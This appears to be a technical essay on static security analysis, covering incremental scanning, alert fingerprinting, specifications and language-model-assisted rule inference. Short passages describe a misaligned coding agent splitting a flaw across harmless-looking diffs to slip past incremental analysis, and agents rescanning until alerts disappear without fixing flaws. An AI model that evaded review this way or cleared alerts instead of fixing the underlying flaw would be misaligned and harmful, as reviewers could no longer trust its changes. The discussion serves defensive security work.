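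Reflection is even harder to analyse because the program chooses a function by name while it is running, as in `call(req.format, doc)`. If Bob controls the name, the call could run almost any function in the program. A sound analyser would have to merge the summaries of all those functions, and the result would be nearly useless. Most tools therefore ignore such calls or rely on a person to list the possible targets. Symmaries doesn't support reflection, programs with several threads, or code written in other languages. When Khakpour and Berthier tested it on Java's library, they described the methods that use these features partly by hand. They had an AI draft some of the descriptions but had to correct several mistakes.

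Shared state affects the size of summaries as well as their accuracy. Suppose the document service remembers each user's theme between requests:

```
set_theme(req):
    session.theme = req.theme

preview(req):
    return read_file("templates/" + session.theme)
```

Bob can send `../private/keys` in one request and collect the file in the next. Neither function calls the other, and no parameter of `preview` reaches the sink. To find the flaw, the analyser has to treat `session.theme` as an extra output of `set_theme` and an extra input of `preview`, and then connect every write to it with every read. Summaries now depend on how many shared variables the program has. If the service stores the theme in a database instead, the analyser has to model the database too, or treat everything read from it as tainted.

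Even within one function, two variables may refer to the same object, so a change made through one also affects the other. Separation logic uses the star to track which cells are different. Symmaries keeps a record for each pair of variables. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables, which helps explain why its more detailed model ran out of time or memory so often.

### Which security properties combine

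Even if the summaries are accurate, a property that holds for every part may not hold for the whole program. Some safety properties do carry over. If no function in the document service can read a file outside the templates folder, neither can the service, because a run of the service consists of steps taken by its functions. But "the service sends at most one e-mail per request" doesn't carry over, because two functions that each send one e-mail will together send two. To check this property, each function's summary has to include the number of e-mails it sends.

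For deterministic programs that run one command after another, noninterference carries over too. Suppose C₁ and C₂ both satisfy it, and two runs start with the same public data. After C₁ the public data is still the same in both runs, so it is also the same after C₂. This is why a security type system can check a program one command at a time, using the rule:

```
S₁ : ℓ cmd        S₂ : ℓ cmd
-----------------------------
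       S₁; S₂ : ℓ cmd
```

A secure program can still have insecure parts, like the earlier one that copies `exists` into `reply` and then overwrites `reply`.

Generalized noninterference, the weaker requirement for programs that make unpredictable choices, is more difficult. For any two runs, it requires a third with the secret of the first and the public result of the second. Dardinier and Müller (2023), in *Hyper Hoare Logic*, give this example, where h is secret and l is public:

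```
y = any integer
l = h + y
```

The program satisfies generalized noninterference because every value of l is possible for every value of h. If y could be at most 9, the program would violate the property, since an observer who saw that l was 20 would know that h was at least 11.

Let C₁ be a command that satisfies generalized noninterference, such as this one, and let C₂ be a command that satisfies ordinary noninterference, such as `l = 2 * l`. The usual rule for combining two commands fails to show that C₁ followed by C₂ satisfies the generalized version, even though this seems obvious. The guarantee for C₂ applies only to runs that agree on l when C₂ starts, and after C₁ they generally don't agree.

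Dardinier and Müller solve this by dividing the runs into small groups. For any two runs of C₁, generalized noninterference ensures that there is a third with the secret of the first and the same l as the second. Since the second and third runs agree on l, the guarantee for C₂ applies to them, and they still agree on l after C₂. The third run therefore has the secret of the first and the final public result of the second, as required.

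This proof has a gap, which is that the third run might never finish. Suppose C₂ is:

```
while l != h: do nothing
```

This command never changes l, so it satisfies the form of ordinary noninterference that covers only runs that end. But after C₁, it ends only when l happens to equal h, so the public result is the secret. Together, two commands that are each secure by their own definition leak the whole secret. Dardinier and Müller therefore add the condition that C₂ must not eliminate runs in a way that depends on the secret. An analyser's summary of C₂ has to include whether C₂ meets this condition, although the definition of noninterference doesn't mention it.

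Researchers found similar problems much earlier in systems that exchange messages. In 1987, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy generalized noninterference but violate it when connected. In the 1990s, John McLean explained that properties of this kind generally survive when systems run side by side or when one sends its output to the next, but not when the second also sends output back to the first. With feedback, the third run that the definition requires may need a different message from the other system, which then needs a different message in return, and there may be no run that suits both. In 2002, Heiko Mantel derived many of the known results from a single lemma and identified another property that still holds when systems that satisfy it are combined.

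Observational determinism, the strict version of the requirement, avoids this difficulty when commands run one after another, because the simple argument about two runs still works. This gives a team that wants to check secrecy from summaries another reason to choose it.

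## Incremental analysis: re-checking only what a change affects

An incremental analysis reuses earlier results after a code change and recomputes only those the change can affect. An analyser can do this by saving the summary it computes for each function.

Many analysers are both compositional and incremental, but some are only one of the two. An analyser that deletes its summaries after each run is compositional but not incremental, while one that updates a single set of facts about the whole program after each diff is incremental but not compositional. Summaries make reuse easy because each one depends on only a few things, so the analyser can quickly work out which ones a diff might affect.

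### Recomputing summaries after a diff

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the functions that the diff adds or edits.
2. Take a function from the list, callees before callers, and recompute its summary from its current code and its callees' stored summaries.
3. If the new summary is the same as the stored one, go no further with this function. Otherwise, store the new summary and add the function's direct callers to the list.
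4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

Stopping early in step 3 is safe because a summary depends only on the function's code, its callees' summaries and the analyser's rules. If none of these has changed, recomputing the summary would give the same result.

For diff B, the list starts with `template_path`, the only function the diff edits:

```
                 stored summary     new summary
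template_path    (no flows)         theme → result            changed
render           doc → result       doc → result
                                    theme → read_file         changed
download         (no flows)         req.theme → read_file     changed, REPORT
load             (no flows)         (not recomputed)
```

`download` has become vulnerable although none of its lines changed. The diff shows only a short function that joins two pieces of text. It doesn't show that the theme comes from a request, or that the result goes to `read_file`. A person, analyser or model therefore needs to read more than the diff to find the vulnerability.

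If the agent had written `return "templates/" + clean(theme)` instead, the new summary of `template_path` would have matched the stored one, so the analyser would have stopped after one function.

Recursive functions need more care. Suppose two functions call each other, and an agent edits one line:

```
  first(a):
-     if ready(a): return a
+     if ready(a): return "plain"
      return second(a)

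  second(a):
      return first(a)
```

Before the edit, both functions had the summary `a → result`. Now they can only return "plain", so both summaries should be empty. But if the analyser recomputes `first` using the stored summary of `second`, it finds that `a` can still reach the result through `second`. The summary of `first` comes out unchanged, so the analyser stops. This leaves a false alarm that no later run removes, because each summary now depends only on the other. To avoid this, the analyser has to reset all the summaries in the group to empty and start again.

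### How much time this saves

Some made-up but realistic numbers show how the cost varies. Suppose a program has 50,000 functions and each summary takes 20 milliseconds to compute:

| Diff | Summaries recomputed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Any diff, without reuse | 50,000 | 1,000 s |
| Edits a few functions and affects 45 summaries in all | 45 | 0.9 s |
| Edits a helper with 30,000 callers, and its summary changes | about 30,000 | 600 s |
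| Edits the same helper, and its summary stays the same | 1 | 0.02 s |

At 1,000 diffs a day, full runs would take about 278 hours of machine time, while incremental runs of 0.9 seconds each would take 15 minutes. The time a run takes depends little on the size of the diff. Re-checking a one-line edit to a widely used helper can take 600 seconds, while a new thousand-line feature may take almost no time if nothing else calls it yet.

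The level of detail in the summaries also affects how much has to be recomputed. Most edits don't change a summary that records only which parameters reach which sinks. Including line numbers lets the analyser show developers the path of a flow, but then adding a blank line to a widely used helper function could trigger thousands of recomputations. An analyser can avoid this by storing such details separately and ignoring them in step 3.

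Facebook timed Infer on OpenSSL, which has more than 300,000 lines of code. Translating the code into Infer's own format took 5 minutes, and the full analysis then took 22 minutes on one processor core. After a fix added a null check to one file, an incremental run took 41 seconds, including translation. Infer processed only the changed file in that run, so the measurement doesn't show how long a run takes when a change affects many callers.

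### Updating a database of facts

Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts by rules, offers a way to do incremental analysis without summaries. Three rules are enough for a simple taint analysis:

```
tainted(x)   if   source(x)
tainted(y)   if   tainted(x) and flows(x, y)
alarm(x)     if   tainted(x) and sink(x)
```

The analyser extracts the other facts from the code. For the document service, these include `source(req.theme)`, `flows(req.theme, theme)` and `sink(path)`, where `path` is the text passed to `read_file`. Diff B adds the fact `flows(theme, path)`. An incremental Datalog engine derives `tainted(path)` and `alarm(path)` from it and leaves its other facts unchanged. Removing a fact is harder, because the engine has to check whether each conclusion still follows from other facts, and two conclusions may be supported only by each other, like the summaries of `first`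 and `second`.

CodeQL, GitHub's code analyser, translates its analyses into Datalog, but for years it repeated the whole analysis on every run. *Incremental CodeQL*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes a project that took about six minutes to scan, even if a developer had only corrected a typo in a comment.

Szabó (2023), in *Incrementalizing Production CodeQL Analyses*, first measured how much of an old result could be reused by comparing the results for successive commits in six Ruby projects, using an analysis based on CodeQL's search for SQL injection. Initially, almost none of it could be. For a 73,000-line e-commerce platform, the result contained 217 million entries on average, and a typical commit added or removed 209 million. This happened because CodeQL numbered the parts of a program in sequence, so adding one line near the top shifted the numbers of everything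 after it and made nearly every entry look new.

Szabó replaced these numbers with identifiers based on each part's position in its file's structure, and reused the old identifiers for values that the analysis itself creates. Commits of up to 1,000 lines then changed at most about 5% of the result. He then built a prototype that updated the result within about 15 seconds for commits of that size. But the engine stores intermediate results at every step so that it can pass on only the differences, and the first run took over an hour and used up to 70 gigabytes of memory, ten times what GitHub's standard machines had. A hybrid version, which recomputed the non-recursive parts from scratch, reduced the first run to about 15 minutes and 20 gigabytes, and its updates still took less than a minute.

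*FlowLog* (2026) describes a Datalog engine that was faster than three rivals on every benchmark tested. The engine also has an incremental mode, in which the user enters facts to add or remove. The benchmark results are for complete runs, though, so they don't show how quickly it handles a diff.

### Recomputing only what someone asks for

An analyser can also save time by computing results only when they are needed. Stein, Chang and Sridharan (2021) combine this with incremental analysis in *Demanded Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)*. Their method stores every intermediate result in a graph, with arrows from each result to those that depend on it. After an edit, it follows the arrows and marks everything downstream as out of date. It recomputes a marked result only when a query from a developer or tool depends on it.

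Loops are the difficult part because an analyser goes through them repeatedly until its description of the variables stops changing, so the result for the start of a loop depends on itself. Stein and colleagues avoid this circularity by giving each round its own place in the graph and adding rounds one at a time, as needed. If someone edits the loop, the method discards the later rounds and begins again. The method works with widening, which many earlier incremental methods couldn't handle, and Stein and colleagues prove that it always gives the same answers as a complete run.

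In tests on programs that grew by 3,000 random edits, with five questions after each edit, the method answered 95% of the questions within 1.2 seconds. That was less than a fifth of the time needed by the next best version, which lacked one of the two techniques. The programs were artificial and used a small part of JavaScript, without recursive functions or dynamic dispatch, so the method's results on real code would probably be worse. The method is better suited to a programmer or agent who wants an answer while still editing than to reviewing a finished diff, for which the analyser usually has to check every entry point anyway.

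### What GitHub put into production

GitHub has introduced incremental scanning in stages. In May 2025, CodeQL began computing alerts only for changed code, according to GitHub's *Incremental security analysis makes CodeQL up to 20% faster in pull requests* (2025). In tests on more than 8,000 repositories, JavaScript and TypeScript had the largest average speedups, and the scans in those languages that benefited most became 58% faster.

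In March 2026 CodeQL also began to reuse results. It keeps a database for the main version of the code, builds a small one for the files that a diff changes, and combines the two. GitHub (2026) measured the effect in over 100,000 repositories for five languages, and GitHub (2026) added C/C++ and Go in June, with data from over 15,000. The table shows the average speed-up over seven days, grouped by how long a full scan takes:

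| Language | Under 3 minutes | 3 to 7 minutes | Over 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript/TypeScript | 29% | 47% | 70% |
| Python | 11% | 57% | 70% |
| Ruby | 10% | 43% | 63% |
| Java | 22% | 32% | 51% |
| C/C++ | 17% | 34% | 46% |
| Go | 9% | 16% | 25% |
| C# | 4% | 6% | 8% |

If a 70% speed-up means 70% less time, a ten-minute scan now takes three minutes, which is useful but still far from proportional to the size of the diff. GitHub's *Using incremental analysis with the CodeQL CLI*, a guide for teams that run CodeQL on their own machines, advertises scans up to ten times faster. It also says that results are more accurate with a recent database of the main version than with an old one. CodeQL's reuse therefore seems to be approximate, whereas the method of Stein and colleagues always gives the same answers as a full run.

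### Reporting only new issues

An analyser run for the first time on an old code base may find thousands of issues, far too many to show on every diff, so most tools report only the issues that a diff introduces. To do this, the tool has to match alerts in the new version to the same alerts in the old one.

Line numbers are a poor guide. Suppose the document service already has the `preview` function, which reads a file named by `session.theme`, and nobody has fixed it. Diff B shortens the program by one line:

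```
before diff B:   path traversal, session.theme → read_file, line 58

after diff B:    path traversal, session.theme → read_file, line 57
                 path traversal, req.theme → read_file, line 11
```

Infer gives each alert a fingerprint, computed from the type of bug and the parts of the error message that don't depend on its location. It analyses the program with and without the diff and reports the alerts whose fingerprints occur only with the diff. In the example, it reports just the alert about `req.theme`, whereas a tool that compared line numbers would report both alerts as new.

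If a fingerprint contains too much detail, renaming a variable can make an old alert look new. With too little detail, the tool can mistake a new alert for an old one. Suppose an agent fixes `preview` but adds another function with the same flow from `session.theme` to `read_file`. The two alerts might have the same fingerprint, in which case the tool would report nothing.

CodeQL uses the location of the change instead. For data flows, the documentation in GitHub's *CodeQL library for Go* describes a filter that keeps only paths whose source or sink lies in the changed lines. In diff B, the source is in `download`, the sink is in `render`, and the only changed line is in `template_path`, between them. Under that rule, CodeQL would leave the flaw out of its report on the diff, even if its analysis could find it. A scan of the whole main version would report the flaw, but only after the merge.

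Deleted lines raise the same problem. According to GitHub's guide, a deletion produces no range of changed lines. If `template_path` had cleaned the theme on a separate line, `theme = clean(theme)`, a diff that only deleted that line would have no changed lines for an alert to match. Removing a safeguard is one of the most dangerous changes, so a team that filters alerts by location should also compare the complete lists of alerts from before and after each diff.

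### Results at Facebook

The best evidence on how developers respond to such tools comes from Facebook (now Meta). At first, Infer ran nightly on the company's whole Android code base, and the Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it found to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% were false alarms. When Infer instead commented on diffs during code review, the fix rate rose to over 70%, with the same analysis and the same rate of false alarms.

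Facebook's developers gave two reasons for reporting issues during code review rather than in a nightly list. An issue from a nightly list interrupts whatever the developer is working on, while a comment during review arrives when they are already thinking about that code. It is also hard to find the right person to fix an old issue, since they may have left the company, whereas an issue in a diff can go to the diff's author. Speed matters so much because the comments have to arrive during review. Infer typically took 15 to 20 minutes on a diff, including the time to fetch and build the code, while a run on a whole app could take more than an hour.

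This wasn't a controlled experiment. The nightly list contained old issues in code already in use, and developers may reasonably have thought many of them were harmless. It is also unclear how far the result applies to coding agents, which can switch tasks easily and so might work through a nightly list.

Zoncolan, which tracks tainted data through Facebook's website code, reports its findings in three ways. For the most reliable types of alert, it comments on the diff. Alerts that need an expert go to the security engineer on duty, who can block the diff. The rest go on a list that the security team checks after the merge. In 2019, only about a third of Zoncolan's alert types were reliable enough to use during review.

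Even so, those types found most of the serious flaws. Over six months, Facebook stopped 211 severe issues at review and found 122 on the list. Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019) gives similar results for all of 2018, when the tool helped find more than 1,100 issues that needed immediate action. Zoncolan reported 46% of these directly to the code's authors, usually before the merge. The engineers on duty handled another 33% before the merge. The remaining 21% were typically found afterwards, often because someone had written a new rule and run it on the whole code base.

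Zoncolan found 43.3% of the severe security bugs at Facebook, more than either manual security reviews or the company's bug bounty program. It had about 11 known misses, but that count includes only bugs that were of types Zoncolan was designed to find and that somebody found in another way. It would leave out, for example, missing permission checks of a kind that no rule covers.

Facebook later built similar analysers for other languages. Facebook's *Pysa* describes one for Python that uses the same algorithms as Zoncolan, and Mariana Trench does the same for Android apps. Facebook (2021) reports that automated tools found over half of the security vulnerabilities in its apps in the first half of 2021. That share isn't directly comparable with the 43.3%, which covers only Zoncolan and only severe bugs.

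### Old flaws and new rules

A tool that reports only new issues doesn't report flaws that were already in the old version. This is tolerable while the surrounding code stays the same, but a later diff can make an old flaw much worse. Suppose only the service's administrators could use `preview`, so the team left its flaw unfixed. An agent then makes the page public. The flow from `session.theme` to `read_file` hasn't changed, so its alert keeps the same fingerprint and the tool doesn't report it. Zoncolan's list for the security team is one safeguard against this, because it includes every alert in the current code, old or new.

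Changes outside the program's own code can also make stored results wrong. Suppose that a week after diff A introduced `to_pdf`, the team adds it to the list of protected operations. No function has changed, so the analyser's list in step 1 is empty and it recomputes nothing. It doesn't report the missing check in `export`, even though the rules now cover it. The same can happen when someone corrects a library model, changes an access policy or upgrades a library whose code the analyser doesn't read.

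When a rule or model changes, the safe response is to discard every stored summary and start again. In the example with 50,000 functions, this takes 1,000 seconds, which is acceptable once a week but adds up if every other diff from an agent brings in a library with a new model. An analyser can instead record which rules and models it used for each summary, and recompute only the summaries that used the one that changed. Upgrading the analyser itself usually still requires a full run, as it does with CodeQL.

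Dynamic dispatch creates a less obvious dependency. Suppose an agent adds a new kind of document with its own version of `to_pdf`. Existing calls to `doc.to_pdf()` can now run this version, but the functions containing those calls haven't changed, and neither have the summaries of the functions they could already call. The analyser has to detect that the set of possible callees has grown. If it misses even one such dependency, reusing results makes an otherwise sound analysis unsound.

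### Harmless diffs that add up

An attacker, or a misaligned coding agent, could split a flaw across several diffs so that each looks harmless. The `session.theme` flaw is easy to split, with `set_theme` in one diff and `preview` in another. If the diffs arrive one after the other, an incremental analyser still reports the flaw when a diff completes the path from source to sink, because its stored summaries cover the whole current program.

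Incremental analysis can miss a flaw that is split across two diffs if both are under review at the same time. The analyser checks each diff against a version of main that doesn't yet contain the other, so it finds nothing wrong with either, and the flaw appears only once both are merged. Agents that submit many diffs in parallel make this more likely, even without bad intent. The remedy is to run the analysis again on the combined code, just before each merge or soon afterwards.

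Permissions are harder because each change may be one that somebody wanted. Suppose a reviewer approves a diff that lets the editors of a document share it. A month later, another diff makes everyone who receives a document an editor so that they can correct mistakes. Each change seems reasonable, but together they let anyone who receives a document pass it on to anybody else. A tool that compares each policy only with the previous one correctly reports two small extensions of access, but not their combined effect. Comparing the current policy with a fixed limit, or occasionally with the policy from a year ago, would reveal that effect.

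Flaws can also build up when a model revises its own code. Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, put code through repeated rounds of "improvements" by a language model, with four styles of prompt and 400 samples in all. The number of critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. Newer models may do better, but the result is a good reason to scan every revision, since a clean scan of the first version is poor evidence that later versions are secure.

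### When an alert disappears

GitHub scans a diff again whenever its author adds a commit, and closes an alert if the new commit fixes the problem. Facebook's fix rate similarly counts a report as fixed when a code change makes the report go away. But an analyser can only determine that it no longer finds the flaw, not that the flaw is gone. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) found in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* that when an alert disappears after an ordinary-looking change, this is weak evidence of a fix.

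This matters more with coding agents, because it is easy to set one up to edit and rescan until no alerts remain. Nobody then needs to understand the flaw, and a high fix rate may partly measure how good the agent is at clearing alerts rather than fixing flaws. For serious alerts, a team can ask for more direct evidence, such as a test showing that sending `../private/keys` as the theme succeeds on the old code and fails on the new.

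## Specifications: where the rules to be checked come from

The `export` function from diff A is flawed only because the service's documents are private, which the function's code doesn't show. An analyser can report the flaw only if someone has supplied the rule that `export` breaks.

A specification is a precise statement of what the code must or must not do. The lists, policies and library models in the earlier sections are all specifications of a kind. How hard it is to get one depends mostly on who knows the rule:

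| Kind of rule | Example | Who can supply it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | No program writes outside the memory it has reserved | The designers of the language or analyser | Every program |
| Per library | The path given to `read_file` is a sink | Anyone who knows the library | Every program that uses the library |
| Per application | A user sees only their own documents | The people responsible for the service | One program |

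Universal rules come with the tools, so a team doesn't have to write them. Library rules take a lot of work to write, but people can share them. Most permissions flaws break an application's own rules, which nobody outside its team can be sure of.

### Writing a rule for the document service

"A user sees only their own documents" is clear enough to a person, but an analyser needs to know what "sees" means. One checkable version is:

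```
for every entry point f, request req and document d:
    if f(req) returns text from d, then d.owner == req.user
```

Taint analysis can track which results contain text from a document. `download` satisfies this rule and `export` breaks it. The rule doesn't cover implicit flows, so a service that reveals which documents exist could still pass.

It is easy to write a rule that looks similar and is useless. Suppose someone adapts one from another service, where every user has a role:

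```
for every entry point f, request req and document d:
    if req.role == "customer" and f(req) returns text from d,
    then d.owner == req.user
```

Requests to the document service have no roles, so the rule's condition never holds. Every version of the service therefore satisfies the rule, including one that sends all documents to everybody. The analyser reports nothing, just as it does when the code is correct.

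Another mistake is to leave out a path:

```
for every request req and document d:
    if download(req) returns text from d, then d.owner == req.user
```

This rule is true and worth checking, but it allows `export` to do anything. The rule was complete when `download` was the only entry point, and diff A made it incomplete without changing the rule.

A team can test a rule by breaking the program on purpose. If someone deletes the ownership check from `load` and the analyser still reports nothing, the rule doesn't work. This test reveals the flaw in the rule about customers, but not the one in the rule about `download`, which catches a broken `download` but doesn't cover other entry points. To find that gap, the tester would have to break every entry point in turn, including those that agents add later. It is safer for the tool to read the entry points from the code that connects web addresses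 to functions.

### Inferring rules from common practice

Since people write down so few rules, researchers have tried to extract them from code. Engler, Chen and colleagues, in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, did this in 2001 for the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD. They begin with templates such as "Does security check Y protect X?" A tool fills in X and Y with operations from the code, counts how often X occurs (n) and how often Y comes first (e), and computes a score:

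```
z = (e/n − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)
```

The 0.9 is the share of correct uses that Engler and colleagues typically expect for a real rule. The score is high when the rule applies in many places and the code follows it in nearly all of them. The tool lists the exceptions to the highest-scoring rules first, and a person reads down the list until too many entries are false alarms.

Here is the score for the candidate rule "an ownership check comes before returning a document" in three imaginary services:

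| Functions that return a document | With an ownership check | z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.9 |
| 100 | 60 | −10.0 |

In the service with 99 checks, the one function without a check probably has a bug. The service with two functions, like the document service after diff A, has too little code to infer anything from.

Engler and colleagues also look for contradictions, which don't require a majority. The kernel, the core of an operating system, must never directly use a memory address that an ordinary program supplies, because a bad address could crash the machine or give an attacker control. It must use special copying routines instead. A programmer who passes an address to one of these routines must believe it came from outside. If they also use the same address directly, they must believe it is safe. One of these beliefs is wrong, so the tool can report a bug without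 knowing which. This method found 35 security holes in the two systems, all of which led to patches, and raised 19 false alarms.

### Rules from language models

Language models can supply library rules because they have seen so much code that uses the libraries. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, combine a model with CodeQL to search Java projects for one type of flaw at a time:

1. CodeQL lists the library calls in the project and the parameters of its public functions.
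2. The model labels the ones that are sources or sinks for this type of flaw.
3. CodeQL uses these labels to search for paths from sources to sinks.
4. The model reads each path with some of the surrounding code and discards those that look like false alarms.

One flaw that IRIS found was in cron-utils, a library for handling schedules. If a user enters an invalid schedule, the library copies the text into an error message and passes the message to another library, which runs any expressions inside it. An attacker could use this to run commands on the server. CodeQL comes with hand-written lists for more than 360 Java library modules, but the model had to supply missing entries that CodeQL needed to find this flaw.

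Li and colleagues tested IRIS on 120 known flaws, each in a different project. CodeQL alone found 27, and IRIS with GPT-4 found 55. IRIS did best when GPT-4 labeled both the sources and the sinks. It found 36 flaws with GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's sinks, and only 24 with CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sinks.

On average, about 85% of IRIS's alarms in a project were unrelated to the known flaw, compared with 90% for CodeQL. These figures overstate the false alarm rate because they count alarms about other real flaws as false. When Li and colleagues read 50 alarms, they found 27 plausible. Even so, with nearly half its alarms wrong, the tool is hard to use on every diff.

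GPT-4 may have memorized some of these flaws from its training data, since they were public. But IRIS also found four previously unknown flaws in the current versions of 30 projects, which memorization can't explain. This version of GPT-4 dates from January 2024, so a current model would probably do better. The IRIS project's dataset has since grown to 213 flaws of 49 types.

*Rise From The Ashes* (2026) sorts later systems by what the model contributes. In some, the model only judges alerts or labels calls, and in others it writes the analyser's rules. KNighter, for example, uses past patches to write checkers for the Linux kernel (*vEcho*, 2026). *vEcho* also criticises IRIS because it learns nothing from the flaws it confirms and so can't look for similar ones elsewhere in the code.

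QLCoder goes furthest. Its agent starts from the public description of a known flaw and writes a complete CodeQL query to detect it. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that all of QLCoder's queries ran and 53.4% succeeded. That rate isn't comparable with IRIS's 55 out of 120, because IRIS is given only the type of flaw. QLCoder is better suited to checking that an old flaw doesn't return. Its results got worse when the agent could compile and run queries without limit, because it did so too often. *Less Is More* takes this as evidence for giving the model a narrower role.

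### When the code or the model is wrong

All of these methods can learn the wrong rule. Suppose that agents wrote the 100-function service in the table above and left out the ownership check in 40 functions. The score falls to −10, so the tool discards the correct rule and reports none of the 40 flaws. Engler and colleagues accept this risk, remarking that "Programmers are usually right." That was reasonable when hundreds of people wrote the code independently, but it is less so when one model writes most of it, because the model can repeat the same mistake everywhere.

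Using that model to infer the rules may not help. If it has wrongly learned that a library call makes paths safe, it will use the call in its code and then label it as a sanitizer, so the code will match the rule even though both are wrong.

A search for contradictions needs only one place where the code is right. Engler and colleagues found that programmers had copied the same error into twenty places, using an address before testing whether it was valid. A majority vote would have counted those copies as evidence of normal practice, but each copy contradicted itself, so their tool could report them all.

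The rules can also come from sources other than the new code, such as library documentation, past security patches, or a version of the program from before the agents started work. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) describes a system that draws on a project's documentation and change history, then tests the language model's suggestions against facts about the program. A second model from another company may also help, though models trained on similar code probably share some mistakes.

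The most dangerous labelling mistake is to mark an ineffective function as a sanitizer, because that hides real flaws. Marking a harmless call as a sink causes false alarms, which people notice. IRIS doesn't ask the model for sanitizers, which avoids the more dangerous mistake, although the model can still discard a real flaw when it filters the alarms. A team could let a model add sources and sinks freely but require a person to approve every sanitizer.

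These replies work fairly well for library rules, because there is plenty of evidence about how a library behaves. They work much less well for an application's own rules. If no function in the document service had ever checked ownership, its code would contain no contradiction and no majority to learn the rule from.

### Making the flaw impossible to write

Another approach is to change the code so that it needs simpler rules. SQL injection is the standard example. Suppose the document service lets users search by title:

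```
db.run("SELECT * FROM docs WHERE title = '" + title + "'")

db.run("SELECT * FROM docs WHERE title = ?", title)
```

In the first version, Bob can enter `' OR '1'='1` as the title. The first quotation mark ends the title early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command and returns every document. The second version is a parameterized query, which sends the command and the title separately, so the database never treats Bob's text as a command. With parameterized queries, an analyser only has to confirm that the first argument of `db.run` is always a constant. It can do this one line at a time, without following the title through the program.

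*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) tested three styles of prompt and fine-tuning on five models. All of these methods worked best on SQL injection, which they could remove completely. Input validation was harder to fix, and the validation code that models added often introduced new flaws. This may be because a parameterized query looks much the same in every program, while correct validation depends on what the application should accept.

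Facebook's XHP protects web pages in the way parameterized queries protect databases. It gives the parts of a page a different type from text, so when a programmer inserts a user's text into a page, it stays text and never becomes a script. When Facebook's engineers designed Zoncolan, they started from a list of past security bugs and found that the language or a framework now prevented most of them, so they could focus Zoncolan on the rest.

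The same idea works for permissions. A capability is a reference to an object that also carries the permission to use it, and that a program can't make up for itself. In a capability-passing style, a function can use only the objects that it receives. The document service could call `load` before it calls any other function, and pass on the result:

```
export(doc):
    return to_pdf(doc)
```

This version of `export` has no access to `db`, so an agent couldn't write diff A. The style also prevents the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy's compiler would have received an open file from the user instead of a file name, and the user couldn't have opened the billing file.

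In most languages, though, any function can import the database and ignore the convention, so a tool has to forbid the import.

### Constraining the agent

An agent may ignore written instructions, especially long ones. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) therefore proposes relying on constraints that tools enforce before the code runs. These include strict types, records that can't change after creation, and a separation between functions that only compute and functions that affect the outside world. The agent works in a virtual machine that can reach only approved websites. Rules that the tools can't enforce go into a comment at the top of the file they apply to.

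Winninger tested whether such constraints make code easier to review. The test program had about 500 lines of Python and came in an ordinary and a constrained version, each with the same 11 backdoors, which are flaws that someone hides on purpose. A small model, Gemma 4 e4b, reviewed one function at a time, with or without a tool for looking up what other functions do. It found this many of the 11:

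| | Ordinary code | Constrained code |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lookup tool | 6 | 9 |
| With the lookup tool | 9 | 10 |

Three of the backdoors broke rules that applied to the whole program. Without the tool, the reviewer found none of them when the rules were in a separate document and all three when the rules were next to the code. This suggests that any team could benefit from keeping each rule beside the code it governs, which takes little effort.

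The experiment is too small to prove much, since each backdoor accounts for nine percentage points, and Winninger calls it preliminary. In an earlier trial with a single general prompt, the reviewer found five of eight backdoors in the ordinary code and four of eight in the constrained code, so the prompt mattered as much as the constraints.

### Feeding alerts back while a model writes

An analyser's rules can also guide a model while it generates code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this, including two of its own. In those two, Semgrep runs after every line. When Semgrep raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged code and shows the model the alert before generation continues. The "Comment" method inserts the alert into the code as a comment, while "Steering" adds it to the model's instructions,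 along with a recommended fix.

They compared these with three older methods that work on finished programs. FDSP has the model propose repairs until an analyser called Bandit reports no problems. PromSec has the model rewrite the program to reduce the number of weaknesses Bandit finds, but never shows the model Bandit's alerts. Self-Refine has the model criticise its own code without an analyser.

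The study used three models and three sets of Python tasks. To avoid judging the methods by the alerts they were designed to remove, Lunghi and colleagues measured security with tests, real attacks or a separate model acting as judge. The best results came from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, 73 tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag their solutions:

| Method | Works | Judged secure | Both | Works, no alerts | Output tokens |
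|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1× |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 22.4% | 1.9× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7× |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8× |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 59.4% | 44.7% | 8.2% | 24.1× |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3× |

Steering did nearly as well as FDSP with less than a fifth of the tokens, the units of text that a model produces and that users usually pay for. But it wasn't faster, because running Semgrep after every line took so long. Every method made some programs more secure and broke others. Self-Refine, which uses no analyser, did about as well as Steering, which means that much of the gain doesn't depend on static analysis.

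No method significantly increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure on the other two sets of tasks, or for the other two models, both from the older Qwen2.5 family.

Missing rules were one reason. On SecEvalPlus, one of the other sets, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so the models had almost no warnings to respond to. Another reason was that some repairs are difficult. Replacing an unsafe XML parser with a safe one takes a small, local change, but removing `eval`, a function that runs text as code, usually means restructuring the program. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases, while the Qwen models broke the program in about a third of theirs.

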